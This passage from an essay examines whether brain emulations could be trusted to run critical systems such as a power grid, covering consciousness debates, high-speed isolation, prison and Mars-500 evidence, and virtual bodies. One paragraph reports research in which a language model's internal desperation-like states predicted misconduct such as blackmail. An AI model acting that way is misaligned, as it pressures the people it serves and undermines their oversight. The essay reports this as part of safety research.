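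Linssen and Koene expect uploading to change a person's personality, needs and goals, simply because it changes their existence so radically. They therefore suggest a first round of tests immediately afterwards, before those changes confuse the comparison. This should help to catch errors in the scan, but slow errors in learning would not have appeared yet. If the engineer is doing badly a year later, the cause might be a fault in the model, her circumstances or the ordinary changes of a year's life. Rerunning that year with more precise arithmetic might reveal a numerical fault, but if she is sentient, it might also make her suffer through the year again.

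### An emulation that felt nothing

An emulation could break down in all these ways without feeling anything. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes a "functional isomorph" of a brain, in which every relevant component has a computational counterpart with the same inputs and outputs. Such a system behaves as the brain would, whether or not it is conscious. If a sudden power failure would have given the original engineer a panic attack, her isomorph would freeze, make frantic mistakes and beg a colleague to take over. Like her, it would sulk after an insult and stop functioning after months of overwork. These failures would threaten the city's electricity just as much if the isomorph felt nothing.

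Chalmers thinks an isomorph would probably be conscious. He imagines replacing a brain's neurons one at a time with perfect substitutes, while the person behaves as usual and goes on saying that she is conscious. If her experience disappeared, it would have to vanish suddenly when a single neuron was replaced, or fade while she sincerely reported that nothing had changed. He finds both implausible.

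Supporters of integrated information theory disagree, because their theory holds that consciousness depends on a system's physical cause-and-effect structure, which software running on an ordinary computer does not reproduce. Tononi and Koch, in *Consciousness* (2014), compare a simulated brain to a simulated star, which does not bend space-time around the computer. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) describes three tiny systems that go through equivalent sequences of states but, according to the theory, do not have the same experience.

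Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, reply that such comparisons don't settle the matter. If consciousness depends on causal organisation, a computer running a brain model might physically have that organisation, whatever an observer calls it. Those who deny that it is conscious have to identify the missing structure. Kanai and Ma do not claim that every simulation is conscious or that present machines have what consciousness requires, so the question stays open. Both sides can accept that an unconscious system might behave exactly like a conscious one, and the safety of the grid depends on how the system behaves.

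Mandelbaum doubts that an unfeeling emulation would do much. He argues that wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, so an emulation without feelings might have no desires, and without desires perhaps no beliefs. It would be a giant calculator that nobody knew how to motivate. But if the emulation is a functional isomorph of the original brain, whatever led the original to approve or reject a piece of software has a counterpart that produces the same decision, even if "desire" is the wrong name for it. If missing chemistry leaves the emulation unable to act, it was built incorrectly, and that inability is itself a breakdown.

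Current language models offer a partial parallel. Goldenberg (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, discusses research by the AI company Anthropic that found 171 internal representations of emotion concepts, including desperation, in its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. These representations influenced what the model wrote and predicted misconduct such as blackmail, though the researchers did not claim that the model felt anything. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues that researchers can study how such states work despite uncertainty about consciousness. Language models are not copies of brains, so these findings cannot be used to estimate how often an emulation would panic. They do make it more credible that a state that works like desperation can lead to bad conduct in a system that may feel nothing.

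Sentience makes a moral difference even where it makes no difference to behaviour:

| What happens to the emulated engineer | If she is sentient | If she feels nothing |
|---|---|---|
| She panics during a power failure | She suffers, and the grid is at risk | The grid is at the same risk |
| She complains that the company ignores her | The company may be wronging her | She makes the same complaint, but there may be no victim |
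| Testers stage a disaster to find her breaking point | They terrify someone | They use up time and computing power |
| The company restores an earlier saved state after a breakdown | She may lose months of her life | The company loses what she had learned |

The right-hand column may be too permissive. Linssen and Koene note that there is no agreement on what would give an emulation moral status, and that the candidates include self-awareness and self-motivated activity as well as consciousness.

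Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, describes the worry that engineering errors could cause a sentient emulation enormous suffering, which researchers would not stop because they could not tell that it was conscious. But he thinks that emulations would be in a troubling position even if their makers solved this problem. He starts from a definition on which someone is extremely vulnerable if she needs something in order to flourish, can get it from only one other person, and that person is free to withhold it. Anyone with access to the engineer's computer could erase, alter or secretly copy an emulation. She would be as dependent as a small child, perhaps for her whole existence, but she would understand her position as an adult does and would never have agreed to it. She could therefore have a real grievance before anyone had hurt her. Chomanski thinks that whether it is wrong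 to create emulations depends largely on whether institutions can stop people from exploiting this power.

The moral limit on testing and repair matters most for safety. Hoel (2026), in *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)*, proposes building AI systems to which no credible theory of consciousness could apply. Developers could more easily justify resetting such systems' memories, retiring them or testing them under simulated attack. He also expects that a system with good reason to believe it is unconscious would have no selfish grounds to object. This solution would not work for a faithful emulation. The original engineer was certain that she was conscious, so her copy will be certain too, and will object to such treatment as a person would. The company could remove that belief only by altering the mind it had chosen to trust.

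The limit applies even though nobody knows whether Emma is conscious. Bradley and Saad hold that a system merits moral consideration if the evidence gives it a non-negligible chance of having moral interests. Emma's makers meet their safety obligations by secretly placing her in virtual situations, and Bradley and Saad count systematic deception among the wrongs that such work can involve. The trials most likely to expose a hidden breaking point, such as a convincing fake emergency or months of isolation, are also among the hardest to justify for a mind that may suffer. If the company refuses to run them, it will put Emma in charge of the grid knowing less about how she behaves under strain.

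## High speed and isolation

A company could keep its emulated engineer in isolation for most of a year without meaning to, just by closing the office for the night. How fast an emulation thinks depends on the computer that runs it. If the computer gets through one second of brain activity in a thousandth of a second, the emulation lives at 1,000 times human speed, and its subjective time is clock time multiplied by 1,000:

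| Clock time | Subjective time at 1,000 times human speed |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds (a person pauses before answering) | 50 minutes |
| 1 minute (a person types a short reply) | Almost 17 hours |
| 8 hours (a night) | 333 days |
| 24 hours | 2.7 years |
| 64 hours (Friday at 5 p.m. to Monday at 9 a.m.) | 7.3 years |
| 14 days (a holiday) | 38 years |

An astronaut on Mars would wait at most about 45 minutes for an answer from Earth, because light takes up to 22 minutes to travel each way. The fast engineer would experience a longer wait than that if a colleague in the next room paused for three seconds.

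Speed by itself would do her no harm. In the rule that describes how a brain changes, x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), t counts the steps of the simulation, regardless of how long the computer spends on each one. If her inputs (I) speed up by the same factor, she goes through the same states in the same order at any speed. A virtual night's sleep feels like a night, and she could not find out how fast she was running by examining her own mind. Trouble starts when something she depends on, such as other people or the electricity grid, does not speed up with her. At about 1,000 times human speed, a one-hour power cut would last six weeks for her.

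According to Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, Anders Sandberg, co-author of the 2008 roadmap, asked whether an emulation has a right to live in real time, so that it can deal properly with people outside the computer.

The company could avoid the mismatch by pausing the engineer, since no subjective time passes for her while she is paused, or by slowing her to human speed so that a manager can talk to her normally. She would therefore spend a year alone overnight only if the company neglected her or wanted the work done by morning. The second reason would probably be common, since getting work done quickly is the main reason to run anyone at 1,000 times human speed.

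High speed also lengthens the time an emulation experiences between inspections. Suppose a manager checks on the engineer once a week and has a long talk with her once a year, as a manager might with a human employee. For her, the weekly checks are 19 years apart and the long talks are a thousand years apart. To give her as much contact as her original had, the manager would need to check on her every ten minutes, day and night, and hold the long talk about every nine hours. A delusion about saboteurs that began at midnight would have 11 months of her time to develop before the office opened at eight.

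Faults in the emulation would have just as long to grow. The learning error that strengthens her reaction to setbacks by 0.1 per cent per subjective day would make that reaction about 2.7 times as strong (1.001¹⁰⁰⁰) after 1,000 subjective days, or one day of real time.

### Hanson on fast and ageing minds

The figure of 1,000 comes from Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016), which describes an economy in which emulations, or "ems", do nearly all the work. He expects the cost of running an em to be roughly proportional to its speed, over a range from a million times slower than a human to a million times faster. An employer would then pay about the same for a subjective hour of an em's work, however quickly it was done. In the introduction, Hanson estimates that the typical em runs at about 1,000 times human speed and that bosses and software engineers run faster than most other workers.

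All this assumes very cheap hardware. If the LessWrong memo's estimate of running costs refers to human speed, an emulation running at 1,000 times that speed would cost $20 million to $80 million per clock hour. Hanson claims only modest confidence in his analysis. *Book Review*, on the blog Slate Star Codex, quotes him as expecting it to usefully inform at least 30 per cent of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and at least 10 per cent whether or not they do.

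Hanson's ems are not lonely, because employers copy whole teams together, and the members work, socialise and retire together. Ems at 1,000 times human speed can meet in virtual reality without noticeable delay if they are within 15 kilometres of each other. One can derive this figure from a human reaction time of a tenth of a second. An em running 1,000 times faster would react in a ten-thousandth of a second, in which light travels 30 kilometres, enough to go 15 kilometres and back.

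Such ems would be cut off mainly from humans and from ems running at other speeds. Hanson expects speeds to cluster into classes, each about eight times as fast as the one below it and with its own culture. The Slate Star Codex review illustrates the problem with an imaginary couple. The man's new job runs at 10,000 times human speed, and the woman's employer will pay for only 100 times, so an hour for her is a hundred hours for him.

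Hanson also makes two claims about how minds wear out, one over hours and the other over centuries. The first is that mental fatigue lowers performance by about 0.1 per cent for each minute of work, while rest restores about 1 per cent a minute. At these rates, one minute of rest offsets ten minutes of work, so performance holds steady when rest takes up one-eleventh of the time. Hanson rounds this to a tenth of the working day, with breaks at least every hour or two, and cites two publications about human workers.

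Fatigue would follow subjective time, so the fast engineer would need a break after four to seven seconds of real time. A manager who asked her to stay on the line for a minute would be asking her to work for almost 17 subjective hours. At 0.1 per cent a minute, her performance would fall to zero by the end, so that rate can only apply to an ordinary stretch of work. The rate also varies between people. Kessler Foundation's *Mental Fatigue May Depend on More Than Your Age* (2026) describes research in which how quickly people tired seemed to depend on their brain health, so two people of the same age might tire very differently. An emulation would presumably start with whatever stamina its original had when scanned.

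Hanson also claims that minds grow inflexible as they adapt to a particular environment. He thinks that within a few subjective centuries, an em can no longer compete with younger ones and has to end or retire to a much slower speed. At 1,000 times human speed, three subjective centuries take less than four months.

He bases this on analogy. In his blog post *Why Does Software Rot?* he says that systems which adapt to one context tend to become fragile and harder to adapt to another, and that he sees this in human and animal brains, software, product design, species and single cells. He was replying to the computer scientist Daniel Lemire, who thought the opposite was true of software. In *Would an artificial intelligence “grow old”?*, Lemire (2015) pointed to the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system. It had over 20 million lines of code from more than 14,000 programmers, and he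 considered it thousands of times more flexible than the original. Lemire attributed the rigidity of old people partly to physical damage, such as lost neurons and inflammation, which would not affect software. He also thought that people who can already make a living from what they know have less reason to learn new things.

Hanson replied that programs like Linux last because they keep their core architecture. Adding content to a system is easy, but its architecture gets harder to change as more content depends on it.

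Lemire's point about physical damage is a good one, because the makers of an emulation need not reproduce the decay of tissue. But in people, experience and tissue have always aged together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes to the decline. Hardly anyone has lived past 115, so Hanson's "few centuries" is a guess. If he is right, the engineer would keep learning facts about new equipment but find it increasingly hard to rethink how a grid should work. She would be less competent in a new kind of crisis, though not necessarily unhappy. A mind too rigid to relearn its job might also be slow to change its values, which could offer some protection against value drift.

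### Prisoners in isolation

Nobody has lived at high speed, so the evidence about isolation comes from people at ordinary speed, much of it from prisons. The most disputed study, *One Year Longitudinal Study of the Psychological Effects of Administrative Segregation* (O’Keefe, Klebe and colleagues, 2010), tested 270 male prisoners in Colorado about every three months for a year. Some were in administrative segregation, alone in a cell for about 23 hours a day. Others had faced a hearing that might have sent them there, or were at high risk of one, but stayed in the general prison population. The researchers divided both sets into men with and without mental illness, and added a fifth group from a psychiatric prison. The questionnaires and short tests included measures of anxiety, depression, hostility, psychosis, withdrawal and thinking.

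All the groups improved between the first and second tests and then stayed about level, although the researchers had expected the segregated men to deteriorate, and those with mental illness to deteriorate fastest. Over the year, 20 per cent of the men improved, 7 per cent got worse, and the rest changed little. The segregated men had more symptoms than ordinary adults, but they already had them on arrival, and so did most of the comparison groups. The men in the psychiatric prison were the most disturbed and showed the most deterioration.

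Critics attacked the study at once. The psychiatrist Stuart Grassian, who had described the effects of solitary confinement in the 1980s, published a reply titled *“Fatal Flaws” in the Colorado Solitary Confinement Study* (2010). He pointed out that the prison's own records showed almost two incidents of suicidal or self-destructive behaviour for every three prisoners in solitary, compared with fewer than one for every ten in the general population. Another psychiatrist, Terry Kupers, complained that the researchers had not interviewed the men and had played down many episodes of psychosis.

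Maureen O'Keefe, the study's lead author, answered her critics in the National Institute of Justice's *Reflections on Colorado's Administrative Segregation Study* (2017). She pointed out that interviews also depend on what prisoners choose to say, and that the men had willingly reported many symptoms on paper. The crisis records were hard to interpret because her team had counted too much, including mentions of hallucinations that had stopped. By that measure, about twice as many men in the psychiatric prison had crises as mentally ill men in segregation. She accepted that her team should have examined the men's earlier medical records more thoroughly.

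The timing of the tests is a more serious weakness. By O'Keefe's figures, the men had spent an average of 30 days in segregation before their first test, so any harm done in the first weeks would have looked like their normal state. Some prisoners also moved between segregation and the general population during the year. The early improvement may have been relief after a hearing and a spell in a punishment cell, though the study cannot confirm this. Jamie Fellner, a Human Rights Watch lawyer who opposed isolation and had served on the study's advisory board, still called it "a serious piece of research", according to Solitary Watch's *Controversial Colorado Study Shows Prisoners “Improve” in Solitary Confinement*.

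The psychologist Craig Haney has met far more isolated prisoners than the Colorado team did. He told the US Senate that he had assessed about 1,000, most of whom had been in solitary confinement for years or even decades. The campaign group Solitary Watch (2026) reports that in one set of 100 interviews, 70 per cent of prisoners felt on the verge of an emotional breakdown. Symptoms were more common where the isolation was harsher. In *The Psychological Effects of Solitary Confinement*, Haney (2018) calls the findings since the early nineteenth century "strikingly consistent", and he rejects the Colorado result. But interviews with people already in isolation cannot establish what they were like before, which is O'Keefe's objection to much of the older research.

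Meta-analyses, which pool the results of several studies, support a position between the two sides. *Shedding Light on “the Hole”* (Luigi, Dellazizzo and colleagues, 2020) combined five studies of 4,517 prisoners and found a standardised mean difference of 0.45 in psychological symptoms. This means that the average score of isolated prisoners was 0.45 standard deviations higher than that of other prisoners. The standard deviation measures how widely scores vary. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average isolated prisoner has more symptoms than about 67 per cent of the others, compared with 50 per cent if the two groups did not differ.

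Isolation was associated with moderately more anxiety and depression (effect size 0.41), psychotic symptoms (0.35) and hostility (0.38), which is close to resentment. In one study of 229,274 people, those who had been in solitary confinement were 1.78 times as likely to die by suicide within a year of release as those who had not.

The average depends on how a meta-analysis uses the Colorado data. Luigi and colleagues included only the first three months. An earlier meta-analysis, which took between 48 and 67 per cent of its effect sizes for psychological symptoms from Colorado, found effects on anxiety and general health but none on psychosis or self-harm. Prisoners with mental disorders are also more likely to be isolated, so some of the difference between isolated and other prisoners probably existed before isolation. Studies that follow prisoners over time should help separate the two,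 but their results also conflict. In Denmark, isolated prisoners stayed anxious and depressed for three months while others improved, whereas in Canada isolated prisoners improved over two months.

A fair reading is that isolation does modest harm on average and severe harm to a minority, and that a year of it in Colorado added little to the problems prisoners already had. Colorado's regime was milder than many. O'Keefe notes that the men took part in programmes and could earn televisions and extra family visits, and she advises against applying her results to harsher prisons.

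### Antarctic winters and a simulated flight to Mars

People who choose isolation tend to do better. Lawrence Palinkas and Peter Suedfeld reviewed the research on polar travellers and station crews in *Psychological Effects of Polar Expeditions* (2008). They found that disturbed sleep, poorer thinking, low mood and quarrels were common, but that only about 5 per cent of people met the criteria for a psychiatric disorder. Many came home more self-sufficient and pleased to have coped. Expeditions screen their applicants, so the 5 per cent figure applies only to people already judged likely to cope.

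In 2010 and 2011, six men spent 520 days confined in a mock spacecraft in Moscow for Mars-500, the longest simulated space flight. Mathias Basner and colleagues report in *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission to Mars* (2014) that two of the men showed no disturbance or distress at any point. One reported depressive symptoms in 93 per cent of the weeks. Another slept so badly that he was often less alert in tests. The two most stressed and exhausted men accounted for 85 per cent of the reported conflicts.

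The crew of a simulated Mars flight reported five times as many conflicts with mission control as with each other. For much of the flight, messages took minutes to arrive. This delay may have contributed to the friction, although the study cannot separate its effect from other causes, such as irritation at taking orders from outsiders. To a fast emulation, every human's reply would seem to take even longer, so this is probably the most relevant result in the literature on isolation.

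Prisoners, polar crews and the Mars-500 volunteers all spent months in confinement, but in very different circumstances:

| | Colorado segregation | Antarctic winter | Mars-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | None | Volunteers | Volunteers |
| Purpose | Little beyond earning privileges | A job at the station | An experiment they had chosen to join |
| Company | Staff at the cell door, some visits | A station crew | Five crewmates |
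| End date | None; two years on average | The return of transport in spring | Day 520 |
| Control over the day | Very little | A good deal outside working hours | Some, within a set schedule |

These differences probably explain much of the gap in outcomes, but nobody knows how much each contributes, because they occur together. The volunteers also started out healthier than the prisoners. O'Keefe mentions a suggestion that prisoners who want less social contact do better in segregation, which would fit with consent being important. Others blame the way staff treat prisoners more than the isolation itself.

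A known end date does not seem to be enough to protect people from the harm of isolation. Disciplinary confinement has a limited term, unlike administrative segregation, yet prisoners still do badly in it. *Association between mental illness and disciplinary confinement* (Giguère, Dellazizzo et al., 2025) describes an American study, with only ten prisoners in each group, in which those in disciplinary confinement were more distressed than those in administrative segregation. In a study of 134,188 people in New York City's jails, disciplinary confinement was the strongest predictor of self-harm, with about ten times the odds. People under punishment may have been in more trouble to begin with, so these comparisons may exaggerate the effect of confinement. Still, they give little support to the idea that people can bear almost anything if they know when it will end.

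The experience of polar crews suggests that company helps, but people in small groups also quarrel about it. The Mars-500 crew had the same food, rooms and schedule, yet some men were fine and others were miserable for months. How someone copes with isolation must depend a great deal on who they are.

### Three ways to run the same engineer

Suppose the company runs its engineer alone at 1,000 times human speed and leaves her running. Human programmers send her 20 changes a day, and each takes her an hour to review, so she has 20 hours of work in every 2.7 years she experiences. The rest of the time she has nothing useful to do and nobody to talk to. In this respect she is worse off than the Colorado prisoners, who at least saw whoever brought their meals. She might have agreed to the job, have a beautiful virtual house and control her own day completely, but that control would be a small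 comfort with so little to fill the day. Her overseers would not know how she was until morning, and the prison evidence gives reason to expect distress, and some risk of breakdown, during that first night.

Now suppose that she belongs to a team of eight emulations who write, test and review the software together at the same speed. They have purpose and company, and if they agreed to the work and know when it ends, their situation is more like an Antarctic crew's than a prisoner's. This removes most of the reasons to expect a breakdown in the first year or so, but the people outside are still slow. When the team needs a decision from a manager, a ten-minute discussion in the office takes a week for the team. Eight people who find their supervisors maddeningly slow, and can complain only to each other, might come to share a low opinion of them. In Hanson's world, a whole city would run at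 the same speed, and a member who tired of her colleagues could find others. The evidence about isolation would then hardly apply, except to her separation from the residents whose electricity she looks after.

The third engineer runs at human speed and has visitors. She experiences eight hours in a night and one week between weekly checks. Apart from her lack of a biological body, she resembles a person who works from home and rarely goes out. What people know about her original is a better guide to her than to either of the others. She might still resent being unable to leave, but more as a wrong done to her than because she is lonely. Her main drawback is that she does no more work than her original did and probably costs far more. She would be much less useful to people who hope that emulations could help to make AGI safe in time.

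So the living conditions that make an emulation easiest to trust also remove one of the main reasons for building it. As a compromise, the company could run her quickly for a subjective working day, which takes less than 30 seconds, and then pause her until someone has read the results. She would never spend an evening alone, but she would do at most one day's work between conversations.

These engineers differ in several ways from the isolated people they are compared to. Polar crews endure cold and months of darkness, and prisoners endure noise, threats and strip searches. An emulation need not experience any of these. O'Keefe objected when critics cited polar exploration and prisoners of war, because those conditions were so unlike those of the prisoners she studied, and an emulation's conditions would be even less like them. Many prisoners in the studies were also ill before isolation,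 while the company would have chosen an engineer with a good record.

An emulation's separation from other people would also differ from a prisoner's. A man who leaves prison after 20 years finds that his children have grown up without him. If the engineer runs alone for a week, she lives through 19 years while her daughter gets a week older. The daughter remembers last Sunday's conversation, but the engineer may have forgotten the sound of her daughter's voice. Nobody has experienced this kind of separation, so it is hard to guess whether it would be easier or harder to bear than a prisoner's.

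The greatest difficulty with the human evidence is duration. At 1,000 times human speed, the engineer would experience a year, the period O'Keefe and colleagues studied, in less than nine hours, and the length of Mars-500 in twelve and a half. Some of the people Haney assessed had spent decades in isolation, which the engineer would reach in a week or two, but Haney met them after any harm had already occurred. No study has compared people before and after decades of isolation with similar people who were not isolated. There is no human evidence for the centuries that Hanson describes.

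The outcome depends heavily on whether people adapt to isolation or accumulate damage from it, and there is some evidence for both. The Colorado prisoners levelled off after a few months. In a survey of Louisiana prisons, which Giguère and colleagues include, each 90-day stay in disciplinary confinement raised the odds of later self-harm by about 3 per cent. That is too small an effect to notice in a year, but one week at 1,000 times human speed would contain almost 78 such periods. If the effect kept compounding at the same rate, the odds would rise by a factor of 1.03⁷⁸, or roughly tenfold. If the engineer levelled off as the Colorado prisoners did, the odds would hardly rise. An employer who left her running for a week would be relying on her to level off, with evidence that covers only the first night.

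## Life without a biological body

A brain scan copies the engineer's brain but not her eyes, heart or stomach. The company decides what she experiences in their place, and people often confuse three arrangements that would be very different to live in. The company could run her brain with no sensory input. It could give her a complete simulated body in a virtual world, with a pulse, an appetite and hands that feel the desk. Or it could give her a hollow body, which looks and moves correctly but has no heartbeat, hunger or hormones. A company could easily build a hollow body without noticing, because a demonstration wouldn't reveal that the pulse was missing.

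### No input at all

The best-known experiments on sensory deprivation began at McGill University in Montreal, where Bexton, Heron and Scott published the first study in 1954. According to *A qualitative analysis of sensory phenomena induced by perceptual deprivation* (Lloyd, Lewis and colleagues, 2011), the researchers paid 22 male students $20 a day to lie on a comfortable bed in a lighted cubicle. Translucent goggles reduced their sight to a haze, gloves and cardboard cuffs dulled their touch, and the hum of fans covered other sounds. They got up only to eat and use the toilet. Many had planned to think about their coursework, but they slept, then grew bored and irritable, and many lasted only two or three days.

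*Changes in Visual Function with Perceptual Isolation* (Doane, 1955), a thesis from the same laboratory, found that most of them reported visual hallucinations after a day or more. Some saw dots, others saw whole landscapes, and some reported feeling like two people. Doane attributes the hallucinations to nerve cells that become oversensitive when cut off from their usual input and fire in patterns of their own, as may also happen in people who feel a limb they have lost. An accurate emulation would inherit whatever rule produces this effect. It would probably also stay awake without sensory input, since cats did not become drowsy when researchers cut the sensory pathways in their brain stems but spared the network that keeps the brain aroused.

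*Demand Characteristics and the Set to Cooperate* (Orne, 1966) describes a test of a simpler explanation, that people in experiments try to produce the results they think the researchers want. In 1964 Orne and Scheibe screened ten people for physical and emotional disorders, asked them to sign a legal release, showed them a red "panic button" and told them to report anything strange. They locked each person for four hours in a well-lit cubicle with a chair, a desk, food, water and some optional arithmetic. A comparison group spent four hours in the same conditions, but without the screening, release form or button. The two groups' test results differed in much the way earlier researchers had attributed to sensory deprivation, although neither group had been deprived of sights or sounds.

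Orne added that real deprivation might still have real effects. Barabasz, Barabasz and O'Neill (1991) repeated his test closely in *Effects of experimental context, demand characteristics, and situational cues*, again with ten people in each group, and found no difference on any measure. By then sensory restriction had a reputation as beneficial, which may have changed what the volunteers expected. Groups of ten are also too small to detect anything but a large effect.

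Newer experiments suggest that expectation only partly explains the effects of sensory deprivation. *Psychotic-Like Experiences and Their Cognitive Appraisal Under Short-Term Sensory Deprivation* (Daniel, Lovatt and Mason, 2014) compared 18 people prone to hallucinations with 18 who were not. Both groups had more psychosis-like experiences without light and sound than in a secluded office, so seclusion alone does not explain them. *Predicting Psychotic-Like Experiences during Sensory Deprivation* offers initial evidence that perception itself changes, rather than people's readiness to report odd experiences.

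But vivid hallucinations are less common than the McGill results suggest. Lloyd and colleagues cite a later review in which only 15 to 20 per cent of participants reported complex ones. People also tend to know when they are hallucinating. Discover's *Scientists made people wear blindfolds for 4 days* describes a study in which ten of 13 healthy volunteers saw things that weren't there, but understood that they were unreal.

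Suggestibility may be the greater danger in someone who approves changes to a city's electricity grid. *Psychological factors in exceptional, extreme and torturous environments*, a research review, reports that people became more suggestible when experimenters deprived them of sight, sound and touch for up to seven days. Early funders of this research were interested in "brainwashing", though they did not admit it at first. An engineer who has just been through such deprivation should probably not approve changes to the grid.

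The company would have little reason to deprive her of input on purpose, but a fault could do so by accident. At 1,000 times human speed, a break of three or four minutes in the link to her virtual world would leave her without input for as long as many McGill students held out. Software that pauses her whenever the link fails would prevent this and should be easy to add.

### People who pay to float

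People also seek out sensory deprivation, usually in a dark, silent pool of salt water at skin temperature. Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues (2018), in *The Elicitation of Relaxation and Interoceptive Awareness Using Floatation Therapy*, had 31 people with anxiety disorders float for 90 minutes and watch a 90-minute nature documentary about a week before or after. Floating lowered their anxiety and muscle tension more than the film did. Their diastolic blood pressure fell by about 13 points while floating, compared with about one during the film. All of them had floated once in an earlier study, so people who had disliked it may have stayed away from this one.

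Repeated floating also seems tolerable. Garland, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *A randomized controlled safety and feasibility trial of floatation-REST*, assigned 75 anxious and depressed people to six sessions in a pool or a reclining chair. Those in the pool groups attended at least 85 per cent of their sessions on average, and nobody had a serious adverse reaction. Jonsson and Kjellgren (2016), in *Promising effects of treatment with flotation-REST*, compared 25 people who had twelve sessions with 25 on a waiting list. The floaters' anxiety symptoms fell, and the improvement lasted at least six months. Because the comparison group was only waiting for treatment, we cannot tell how much of the improvement came from expecting to feel better, whereas Orne's concern was that people felt worse because they expected to.

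Losing track of one's body can be pleasant. In *The micro-phenomenology of Floatation-REST* (Hruby, Wittmann and colleagues, 2026), 14 people interviewed about floating described losing their sense of position and time while their bodily sensations faded and pleasant feelings grew. All of them practised meditation, yoga or something similar, and all could reach a light switch while floating.

A lack of sensory input does not seem distressing in itself. How long it lasts and whether the person can end it probably matter more. Garland and colleagues let some participants float for as long as they liked, up to two hours, and these participants averaged 75 minutes. An emulation with no input and no way to ask for any would be much worse off than either the floaters or the McGill students, who could quit.

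### Years without movement

Locked-in syndrome is better evidence about living for years with very little use of a body. It usually follows a brain stem stroke and leaves people conscious but paralysed and unable to speak. In the classic form, they communicate by blinking or moving their eyes up and down.

Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues (2011), in *A survey on self-assessed well-being*, asked French patients to rate their lives from −5, the worst period they had ever known, to +5, the best period before their stroke. Of the 65 who gave usable answers, 47 (72 per cent) chose zero or above, which the study counts as happy, and their median rating was +3. The other 18 were mostly very unhappy, with a median of −4.

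The survey's main weakness is that the people who answered may not represent those invited. The researchers invited 168 members of a patients' association, and 77 did not reply. Another 26 left out essential answers, and these people had more pain and less education than those in the analysis. The share of the 168 who were happy could be anywhere from 28 per cent, if all the missing people were unhappy, to 89 per cent, if they were all happy. Bruno and colleagues think most of the biases make the patients look happier than they are. Carers also helped with the questionnaires, which may have discouraged complaints. Even among those who called themselves happy, only about half wanted doctors to resuscitate them if their hearts stopped.

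Later research is fairly consistent with the survey. *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome* (Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues, 2015) followed 39 patients from 2007 to 2013. Nearly 75 per cent reported a stable or improved quality of life, according to the summary in *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, and the severity of their disability at the start did not predict how they felt at the end. *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome* (Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama, 2023), a literature review, found that patients rate their lives better than carers and relatives assume.

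Bruno and colleagues also found that people who had been locked in for longer were happier. They may have adapted, or the unhappiest may have died sooner. Unhappiness was associated with anxiety, failure to recover any speech, and dissatisfaction with leisure and mobility. But 55 per cent of the sample had regained some speech and 70 per cent some movement in their limbs. Patients who cannot move even their eyes are the closest match to an emulation whose outputs the company has disconnected, and they cannot answer a survey.

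An engineer with a working virtual body could speak, walk and pick things up, so she would be far less restricted than locked-in patients. If most of them really do find life worth living, losing her biological limbs is a weak reason to expect her to break down. But locked-in patients, floaters and the McGill students all have hearts, lungs and glands, so none of this evidence covers a virtual body without internal organs.

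### What a brain expects from its body

Linssen and Lemmens (2016), in *Embodiment in Whole-Brain Emulation and its Implications for Death Anxiety*, argue that an emulation would need a body of some kind, because the brain areas that handle movement and sensation are too entangled with those for planning and judgement to leave out. They also cite the theory that abstract ideas grow out of physical experience. On this theory, people say that prices are "going up" because they learned as children that the level in a cup rises as it fills.

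The brain receives only nerve signals from the body, so software could supply those signals to an emulation. People adapt quickly to new bodies. When researchers dangle a remote-controlled robot over a cliff, the person seeing through its camera reacts physically as if their own body were in danger. To be convincing, though, a new body needs a boundary and a point of view. Delays spoil the sense of being present, as does a mismatch between where an object appears and where it is felt. Linssen and Lemmens are less sure about a snake's or a crow's body, because human brains and spinal cords lack the circuits for slithering and flying.

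Running an emulation faster makes delays much worse. If the engineer's brain ran at 1,000 times human speed and she used a robot body, an arm movement that took half a second would last more than eight minutes for her. A fast emulation would need a simulated body that ran as fast as its brain.

The choice of body might also affect her character. Linssen and Lemmens describe experiments in which people inferred from their avatar's appearance what sort of person they were expected to be, and behaved accordingly. If a company gave its cautious engineer the body of a swaggering hero, she might become less cautious.

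Linssen and Lemmens mainly ask whether uploading would cure the fear of death. They follow the anthropologist Ernest Becker, who thought that the human body keeps reminding us, through pain, illness and ageing, that we will die. A virtual body could spare the engineer those reminders, but she would still know that her existence depended on hardware and software that others might control. Linssen and Lemmens also expect the body to keep causing anxiety, because any body limits how its owner can sense and act. They think a primitive or restricted one could cause "a type of claustrophobia", and that an emulation would run into its body's limits every day.

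The claustrophobia is plausible, especially if the company saves money by building one office and no outdoors. It is less clear that frustration with a clumsy body is really a fear of death. Linssen and Lemmens suggest testing this by restricting people's freedom in a virtual world and measuring whether their anxiety about death rises.

### A body with nothing inside

A hollow body could satisfy every condition that Linssen and Lemmens set. They say that an emulation no longer needs oxygen or nutrients, which is true of its power supply. But the copied brain would still contain the cells that monitor whether the body is getting them. The brain stem also monitors carbon dioxide in the blood, and a rise makes people feel that they are suffocating. The simulation has to supply some value for carbon dioxide. If that value is too high, the engineer might feel short of breath for as long as she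 ran, even though nothing was wrong in her virtual office.

Interoception, the sensing of the body's internal state, is closely tied to emotion. William James proposed in 1884 that an emotion is largely the feeling of one's own bodily changes. On this view, fear without a pounding heart or shallow breathing would be little more than a cold judgement that something is dangerous. The evidence for such a strong claim is mixed. In the 1960s the psychologist George Hohmann interviewed 25 men with spinal cord injuries, which block much of the feeling from the body. Those with injuries highest on the spine tended to report the greatest loss of fear and anger, but later studies have mostly not found such a loss. People with these injuries also still receive signals from the body through the vagus nerve, which bypasses the spinal cord, and through hormones in the blood.

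Research on anxiety suggests that signals from inside the body can both frighten and calm people. Feinstein and colleagues studied people who fear the bodily sensations that come with anxiety, a trait that predicts later panic attacks. Floating in water made these people more aware of their breath and heartbeat, and many felt their pulse in their ears, eyes or scalp. Yet they became calmer and reported being better able to manage distress by attending to sensations such as the breath. An emulated engineer who felt nothing from inside her body might have fewer alarming sensations, but she could not steady herself by taking a deep breath.

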